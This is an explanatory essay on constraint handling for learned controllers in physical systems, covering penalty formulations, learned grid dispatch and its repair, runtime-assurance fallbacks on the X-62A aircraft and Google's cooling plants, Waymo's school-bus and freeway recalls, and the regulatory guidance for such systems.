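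Designers can approximate a ranking of constraints by solving a single optimization problem with widely spaced penalties. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) does this for electricity grids. Its penalty for cutting off customers is higher than its penalty for adjusting a generator, which is higher than ordinary fuel costs. The program therefore cuts supply only when no generator adjustment works. Penalties are less strict than a true ranking, because many small savings on a minor constraint can together outweigh a violation of a major one.

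The penalties act on slack variables, which measure how far the solution misses each constraint. For the car, with a slack $s$ and a penalty weight $\rho$, the problem is

$$\min_{u,\,s}\ \tfrac{1}{2}(u-u_{\text{des}})^2 + \rho s \quad \text{subject to} \quad u + s \ge u_{\text{req}},\quad 0 \le u \le b,\quad s \ge 0,$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the braking that the learned controller requests and $u_{\text{req}}$ is the braking that safety requires. Suppose the learned controller requests none. With $\rho = 5$, the solution is to brake at only 5 m/s², and the car hits the obstacle at 14.1 m/s. With any $\rho$ of 8 or more, it brakes at the full 8 m/s² and hits at 8.9 m/s. A badly chosen weight can therefore make an unavoidable collision much worse.

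The shape of the penalty also affects whether the controller keeps a limit it can meet. Suppose safety requires braking at 6 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. With the linear penalty and $\rho = 8$, the controller brakes at exactly 6 m/s². With a squared penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho s^2$, and $\rho = 4$, it brakes at only 4.8 m/s² and violates the limit.

In *GridSFM*, Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a logarithmic penalty, $\rho\log(1+s)$, in the mathematical formulation behind a neural network for grid dispatch, where $s$ is the size of the violation. They prove that a local optimum of the original problem remains one in the relaxed problem if every weight $\rho$ exceeds $L/\sigma$. Here $L$ bounds how steeply the cost changes, and $\sigma$ is a lower bound on how independent the active constraints are near the solution. They acknowledge that operators may not know $\sigma$ in advance,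 so the threshold often cannot be calculated. The penalty's slope, $\rho/(1+s)$, also falls as the violation grows. This stops a few examples with large violations from dominating training, but in a controller it would weaken the correction when the violation is largest.

Only safety limits can have slack in a real plant. Relaxing a car's braking limit in software does not let the car brake any harder, and relaxing a physical law produces a false prediction.

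After a violation, the controller should try to bring the plant back to the safe set. The barrier condition $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h$ already requires this, since it makes $h$ rise whenever $h$ is negative. A drone that drifts half a metre inside its safety distance from a wall has $h = -0.5$, and with $\alpha = 1$ the violation shrinks to 2.5 centimetres within three seconds. For the car, full braking can only hold $h$ constant, so the controller cannot recover before the impact and can only reduce the speed of the collision.

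Once the plant leaves the safe set covered by the proof, or the controller needs slack to find a command, the proof no longer guarantees that the limit will hold. Penalties and recovery rules are then a best effort. The guarantee can resume when the plant returns to the set, but only if the proof's assumptions are true. If the violation happened because the road was wetter than the model allowed, returning to the set does not restore the guarantee.

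### Grid dispatch that contradicts physics

A neural network's proposed grid settings usually violate the power balance at some buses, so they describe a state that no real grid can be in. Sending out the generator settings anyway would lead the grid, if it remained stable, to settle into a different state, with line flows that nobody had checked. The remedy is to calculate the state that the settings would produce, then repair or replace the settings if that state breaks a limit.

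*GridSFM* is one of the larger attempts at learned dispatch, with training data from 54 grids. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) tested an open version on 500 scenarios for each of two synthetic grids, both as released and after further training on solved examples from each grid. The cost gaps and mismatches in the table are medians.

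| Grid and further training | Cost gap | Largest active-power mismatch at a bus | Cases with an overloaded line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, none | 5.4% | 648 MW | 100% |
| Texas, 100 examples | 0.4% | 89 MW | 24.1% |
| Texas, 1,000 examples | 1.4% | 56 MW | 17.9% |
| South Carolina, none | 46.0% | 325 MW | 100% |
| South Carolina, 1,000 examples | 1.1% | 56 MW | 100% |

*GridSFM* clips its predictions to the voltage and generator limits, so they never broke those limits. Clipping could not balance the power or relieve overloaded lines. A cost within 1% of the optimum is also weak evidence of feasibility, because the Texas model with the lowest cost gap still had a power imbalance of 89 megawatts at its worst bus in a typical case.

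*GridSFM* also estimates whether a scenario has any feasible solution, but this warning signal was too unreliable to replace an independent check. At the standard threshold, it flagged none of the Texas scenarios as infeasible, not even the two that the conventional solvers could not solve. For South Carolina, the version without further training flagged all 500, although the main solver had solved 488.

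#### Repairing the settings

In *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, Afrin and Ardakanian (2026) tested a simple repair on a 14-bus grid. Their software calculates the power flow that results from the proposed settings, measures the violations, and changes the settings in the direction that reduces them fastest. If a line is overloaded by 6 megawatts, and cutting one generator's output by 1 megawatt reduces the overload by 0.4 megawatts, the first step cuts that generator's output by 15 megawatts. The software then repeats the process, calculating up to 40 power flows in total.

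| Learned method | Feasible before repair | Feasible after repair | Time before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepOPF | 46.0% | 100% | 33 and 70 ms |
| PINN | 21.4% | 100% | 29 and 68 ms |
| FSNet | 98.8% | 100% | 64 and 64 ms |

These averages cover familiar conditions and four kinds of distribution shift. DeepOPF's predictions were feasible in every familiar case but in none of the cases with extreme weather or light load. After repair, costs were 1% to 10% above the cheapest feasible solution from five runs of a conventional solver. A single run of that solver took 220 milliseconds, so the repaired predictions were about three times faster. But the repair is not guaranteed to succeed, and the test used a tiny grid of 14 buses.

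Repairing a network's output with a full solver takes longer on larger grids. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared learned methods on grids of up to 300 buses. A plain neural network took 10 to 18 milliseconds per case, including the power-flow calculation. Adding a full solver repair to a similar network raised the time to 0.23 seconds on 30 buses, 0.56 on 118 and 1.55 on 300. On the largest grid, the repair failed in 108 of 1,000 cases.

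The plain network's error in generator output on the 118-bus grid rose from 0.3% to 87% under a heavy load that the training data did not contain. Only methods that enforced the new limits during operation kept violations low. Liu, He and colleagues rightly attribute much of that success to the solver rather than to the network's ability to generalise.

#### The cost of repair and the case for a solver

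Johnson and Shin calculated the effects of the cheapest possible repair to schedules from the simplified direct-current model that markets commonly use, which ignores losses and reactive power. On average, operators would have to adjust generators with 15.6% of total capacity, and the cost would rise by 1.10%. They did not test learned models, but the result shows that a correction that looks small on paper can disrupt much of the schedule.

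For routine dispatch, the speed of a learned prediction may not justify these repairs. Power markets often clear every 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* (2025). Johnson and Shin cite a solver that handles a grid of 78,484 buses in about 16 seconds on a graphics processor. For one dispatch decision, replacing the prediction with a solver's answer is usually fast enough and safer. Learned dispatch makes more sense for screening thousands of scenarios, where an occasional error only means an extra check.

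The solver can also start from a prediction. Bhan and colleagues report that this cut iterations about 7.5-fold on a synthetic Texas grid. Kemabonta and colleagues measured solving time instead and found much smaller gains. After further training on 1,000 examples, the predictions made the solver 1.55 times faster for South Carolina and 1.12 times faster for Texas, though the Texas result could be due to chance. Starting from the simplified model's answer helped about as much. Without that training, the predictions made the South Carolina solver almost four times slower.

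Some scenarios have no feasible solution. *Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports that learned methods and a conventional solver then generally return different settings with similar levels of violation. Software has to check the solver's status and the remaining violations, or it would send out an infeasible dispatch. Operators may then have to cut some demand, which is what slack in the power balance represents physically.

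### Logging and redesign

Engineers can learn from a violation only if the system records enough to reconstruct it. A useful log contains the measured state, the proposed and issued commands, the constraint that forced a change, any slack, and the versions of the model and software. It should also include interventions that ended without a violation, because these are far more common than violations and often have the same causes.

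The right redesign depends on the events in the log. If a car's filter assumes 8 m/s² of braking and the log contains emergency stops at 6.8 m/s², the assumption is false even if the car has never hit anything. Engineers must then lower the assumed value or exclude the roads where those stops occurred. Frequent corrections in ordinary traffic suggest a problem with the learned controller, while stops with no obstacle present suggest a problem with the sensors or the monitor. In the study by Tsai and Hariri, the fallback had acted in every failed run, so they recommend stronger recovery and replanning alongside the monitor.

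*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this feedback systematic. Each learned component would have a written contract that states the conditions it needs and the properties its outputs should have. Counterexamples from testing would refine the specifications, and engineers would revise the contracts as the model, its training data and the evidence from operation change. The paper is a research agenda, so it does not measure whether this reduces violations.

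Retraining on logged failures can introduce new ones, because the new controller may take the plant into different states. The proof for a Simplex fallback remains valid after the update as long as its assumptions still hold, but engineers have to measure the intervention rate again for each version, because a controller that relies on its fallback more often has more chances to encounter a case the fallback cannot handle.

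## Constraint handling in deployed systems and in the rules for them

Three systems combine these responses in different ways. An experimental fighter aircraft depends mainly on a fallback, Google's data-centre cooling plants depend mainly on repeated checks of each command, and Waymo's robotaxis depend largely on their own driving software.

| | X-62A aircraft | Data-centre cooling | Waymo robotaxi |
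|---|---|---|---|
| Learned part | The agent that flies the aircraft | The model that predicts energy use and temperature | Not specified in the recall report |
| Source of the limits | Flight-test limits that predate the AI | The plant's operators | Traffic law, as the software applies it |
| Check | An automatic monitor and a safety pilot | One check in the cloud and another at the plant | The driving software, sometimes with remote advice |
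| Fallback | Automatic recovery, then the pilot | Conventional control rules | A safe stop by the same system |
| Record | No manual disengagement in the 2023 dogfights | No published count of violations | Repeated violations, some after a fix |

### The X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new flight control software. In April 2026, an AI agent used an infrared sensor to track a T-38 training jet and steer the X-62A to intercept it. Lockheed Martin (2026), which developed the agent, reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. Experimental aircraft typically work with simulated sensor data, according to New Atlas's *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, so the live, noisy data made this a harder test. Lockheed Martin does not give the number of attempts, but even 27 successes in 27 attempts would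 be compatible with a failure rate of up to 10.5% at 95% confidence.

The agents are developed in simulation, so the sim-to-real gap applies to them too. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that, for an earlier project, Lockheed Martin and the school used two simulators to develop a missile-evasion agent and then gave it direct control of the aircraft.

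The aircraft's main protection is a system of "safety trips" that predates all of this software. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The school upgraded the aircraft's computers for machine learning in 2022 but did not change the safety trips. The arrangement closely resembles the Simplex architecture, with a person as the last stage of the fallback.

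Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip things still seem to be going wrong at first and then slowly improve. This is because the aircraft keeps losing height until the recovery brings it level. Suppose it is flying at 200 m/s, 30 degrees below the horizontal, and the recovery takes one second to begin. The aircraft loses 100 metres in that second and another 134 metres as it pulls up to level flight along an arc with a radius of 1,000 metres. The trip must therefore occur at least 234 metres above the lowest permitted altitude.

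The safety trips also let engineers test software that nobody yet trusts. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, call the usual difficulty a "trust gap", in which engineers do not trust a system enough to run the tests they would need in order to trust it. Gray describes the agents as "completely unproven robots", yet he says that every AI flight test so far has carried no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight. That assessment depends on the trips and the pilot, so it is not evidence of how safe an agent would be without them.

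In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because automatic trips can disengage the AI without the pilot's switch. Gray implies that pilots have experienced trips, but does not say how often or whether an AI agent caused them. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that officials withheld the outcome of the dogfights as classified. This makes it hard for outsiders to assess the agents.

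#### Limits set by the user

A second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, ran alongside the April 2026 intercepts. It tested rules to keep autonomous vehicles within operational limits set by the user, according to the school's announcement, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire, 2026). The programme also put another company's autonomous agent on the aircraft. Limits outside the agent are especially useful here because the school can keep them when it changes supplier. The announcement does not describe the rules or report their results, so it is not evidence that they worked.

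*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design in more detail. In this US Air Force Research Laboratory project, a safety filter follows neural networks trained to steer satellites. The filter enforces 14 constraints on motion, power, temperature and the position of other objects. It handles most of them with barrier functions and switches to a backup for those that do not suit one, such as a limit on fuel use. An operator can change the limits, choose a different trained network or override it with scripted commands.

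The project, which the laboratory evaluated in simulation, also found that a network trained behind a filter learns to rely on the filter in risky states, instead of learning to avoid those states, if training does not penalize the filter's interventions. Penalizing each intervention counteracts this and does not weaken the guarantee, because the filter still enforces the limits.

### Data-centre cooling

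Google first used neural networks to recommend settings for the fans, ventilation and other equipment that cool its data centres, and managers decided whether to follow each recommendation. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports energy savings of around 40%, but the operators found the recommendations too laborious to carry out by hand. In 2018, Google announced that the software now controlled the cooling of several data centres directly.

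Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain how it works. Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict the energy use and temperature that would follow from different combinations of actions. The software looks for the combination that uses the least energy within the safety constraints. Three checks limit its choice:

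1. It discards any action in which its confidence is low.
2. It compares the remaining choice with a list of constraints that the operators have defined.
3. The local control system at the data centre checks the instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out.

Monitoring continues after the command is issued. If the AI control system violates a constraint, the plant automatically transfers to a neutral state, gradually to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules can then control the plant, and operators can switch to them at any time.

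The confidence check is the weakest of the three on its own. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never seen, because its confidence estimate is also unreliable there. Google's design accounts for this by applying the other two checks even to high-confidence actions.

The two lists of constraints protect against different faults. The local check can still reject a bad command if the cloud software has a bug or the command is corrupted on its way to the plant. But if both checks use the same temperature sensor, a fault in that sensor could make both of them wrong, and Gamble and Gao do not say whether the checks use separate sensors.

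The local system also has to act between commands from the cloud, because a pump could fail and the plant could warm up well before the next command arrives.

Direct control reduced the energy needed per unit of cooling by about 30%, averaged over time, up from 12% when it began. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to having more training data, as the number of examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million over the same period. But they compare the system with the plants' past performance, so other changes to the plants could explain part of the gain. The 30% saving is lower than the 40% reported for the advisory system. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they kept the direct-control system within a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings for the sake of safety.

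Within that range, the software still found methods that surprised the operators. In winter, it learned to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. This is a good reason to constrain the plant's state rather than prescribe each action. The developers describe the system as safe and dependable but give no count of rejected commands, failovers or violations, so their 2018 account is better evidence for the design than for its failure rate.

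### Robotaxis and school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces this to a conflict between two of the software's goals, staying stopped for a school bus and not blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After this change, the software could treat a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus and start driving again.

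The recall shows how a change to one component can expose a flaw in another. The feature for priority vehicles was older than the release and had not produced this behaviour before. Testing only the new predictions could easily have missed the problem. It is unclear from the recall report whether the prediction method was a neural network, so the case does not establish that learning caused the fault.

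#### Discovery and repair

Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Outside the company, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded violations that the school district reported to police. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October. A monitor that used the car's own priorities might have raised no alarm, since driving on was correct under them.

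Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles. The new version no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus.

The violations continued, and by 1 December Austin's school district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children board and leave buses, and says Waymo refused. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January. At least four had occurred since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

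In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency says most of the incidents occurred after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Most of the Austin incidents reported by January seem to have occurred before the update, so the agency must either know of many later ones or be counting differently. The fix did not end the violations, but these figures do not show how much it reduced them.

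#### A wrong answer from a person

One violation after the update had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that there was no crash.

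A constraint on the car's motion could have prevented this only if the software had also treated the assistant's answer as fallible. The rule "stay stopped while the signals are active" still permits the car to move if it receives wrong information about the signals. Designers could require a second piece of evidence before the car moves, because waiting unnecessarily delays traffic, but driving on wrongly can endanger a child. The second source must be reasonably independent, since two assistants who look at the same unclear image may make the same mistake.

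Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and are safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, since Waymo says human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year before a recent reduction. But a fleet that behaved correctly in 99.9% of 3,000 encounters a week would still break the law three times a week. Waymo's good record on injury crashes is also compatible with these violations, since none of the violations in the recall caused a collision.

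#### A collision near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

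The brakes may have been physically unable to prevent the collision by the time the child appeared, but the car could have been going slower before then. Assuming constant braking, slowing from 17 to 6 mph took a distance proportional to $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$. With the same braking, a car going $\sqrt{253}$, or just under 16 mph, would have stopped in that distance. This estimate is rough, but it shows why NHTSA is right to investigate how the cars are meant to behave near schools as well as how quickly this one braked.

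### Restricting where the cars drive

When software cannot reliably keep to a limit, a company can keep the vehicle out of situations where the software might violate that limit. Waymo has done this for flooded roads and freeway construction zones.

| Problem | First response | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Software update in November 2025, without the pause that Austin's schools requested | More violations, and a federal inquiry in November 2026 |
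| Flooded roads | Tighter weather restrictions and new maps by 20 April 2026 | A pause in service in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Freeway construction zones | A pause in freeway driving, then a software update in June 2026 | More incursions, and a state ban in November |

NHTSA (2026) describes the restrictions for flooded roads as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a permanent one. The pause in May suggests that the restrictions were not enough. Such restrictions also depend on measurement, since the company has to know which roads are likely to flood and when.

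The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles whose software could let them enter a closed zone (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo had suspended freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It began installing the new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving nine days later (NHTSA, 2026).

The problem returned in the autumn, when three robotaxis entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its fixes work. Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and it has temporarily restricted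 freeway driving in its other markets too.

The ban resembles a well-designed return rule in a Simplex system, except that the required margin is evidence. Nine days of updates were evidently not enough to show that the June correction would hold. In the statement CBS News quotes, the state does not specify how many successful encounters with construction zones would be enough.

### Binding law and guidance

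The binding rules in these cases specify an outcome or a test, and none of them requires a proof about the software. Texas law requires every driver to stop and remain stopped for a signalling school bus, but it does not specify how a developer should achieve this. The federal braking standard requires a car to pass specified tests. Recall law applies after a manufacturer or the government finds a defect.

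Documents on the design of learned systems go further into method, but most are not binding. The table sets them beside the binding rules.

| Rule or document | Status in late 2026 | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Texas school-bus law | Binding | An outcome: remain stopped |
| Federal automatic-braking standard | Binding, with later compliance dates | Specified tests |
| California's freeway restriction | Binding on Waymo | Evidence that the correction works |
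| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary industry standard | An independent safety function |
| European and US aviation documents on machine learning | Concept papers and roadmaps | A controlled learning process and an independent monitor |
| SAE and EUROCAE process standard | In development | A documented process with independent verification |
| US nuclear regulator's gap assessment | Analysis of existing guidance | Physics-based models in safety-significant roles |
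| Part 57, for small nuclear reactors | Proposed rule | Not yet in force; anticipates autonomous operation |
| US national-security memorandum, June 2026 | Presidential policy | Rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification |
| Joint government principles for AI in industrial control | Advice | Human oversight and fail-safe behaviour |

ASTM F3269 is the closest of these to the X-62A's safety trips. It describes how to limit the behavior of a complex aircraft function with runtime assurance. The standard is voluntary, so it has legal force only where a regulator adopts it or a contract requires it.

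The aviation documents also cover learning assurance, which applies the discipline of conventional software development to a network's training data, training and testing. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard for the same purpose. Learning assurance can prevent many mistakes, such as testing on the training data, but it does not bound the outputs of the finished network. The guidance therefore combines it with an independent monitor.

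The nuclear regulator's 2024 assessment explains why ordinary testing is difficult. In Grosvenor and colleagues' summary, the reasons include distribution shift, rare inputs, opaque models and the lack of a test oracle, which is an independent way to know the correct output in each test. Without an oracle, a tester can run many cases and still not know how many outputs were wrong. A physics-based model can serve as an oracle for a reactor's temperature if its own errors are small enough.

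#### How much the guidance agrees

Grosvenor and colleagues find the same five demands across the nuclear, aviation and space documents:

1. A validated reference, such as a trusted physical model, makes the final decision.
2. An independent check examines every consequential action during operation.
3. The system handles uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs explicitly.
4. A person can override it.
5. Its developers document the whole lifecycle.

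Grosvenor and colleagues claim in their abstract that guidance "now requires this pattern". In the body of the paper they acknowledge that the documents differ in status and do not form one certification regime, which is more accurate because neither a concept paper nor an unfinished standard is binding. They also have an interest in the conclusion, because they are promoting a system built on the same pattern. Even so, the independent check in the second demand matches the designs of both the X-62A and Google's cooling system, which other organisations developed for very different machines.

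None of the five is a formal proof about the neural network. Hobbs and colleagues give a practical reason in their framework for spacecraft: verification methods for neural networks still work only for small state spaces and short time horizons. They therefore recommend steadily more realistic tests. A controller first runs in simple and detailed simulations, then on the flight processor, then with real sensors and actuators, and later on robots that imitate the spacecraft's motion. At each stage, engineers test the closed loop rather than replaying recorded data.

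Hobbs and colleagues add two safeguards that operate in flight. One monitors the inside of the network for signs that its performance is about to deteriorate, and the other enforces hard limits on its commands. They tested this approach on a learned controller for turning a satellite, taking the controller from simulation to orbit. They chose a comparatively safe task, since pointing a satellite the wrong way may interrupt its power or communications, while moving it the wrong way can cause a collision.

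The pattern in the guidance suits some constraints much better than others. Engineers can measure an aircraft's altitude or a server room's temperature directly, and the physics is well understood, so they can build a check that does not depend on the learned component. No equation determines whether a school bus is showing its lights, so that check needs cameras, a classifier or a person, any of which can be wrong. The second demand is therefore harder for a robotaxi to meet than its wording suggests. The January violation also shows a weakness in the fourth demand, because the person in the loop made the error. A regulator that adopted the five demands as law would have to specify how independent the check must be and how much evidence is needed to show that its source of information is reliable.
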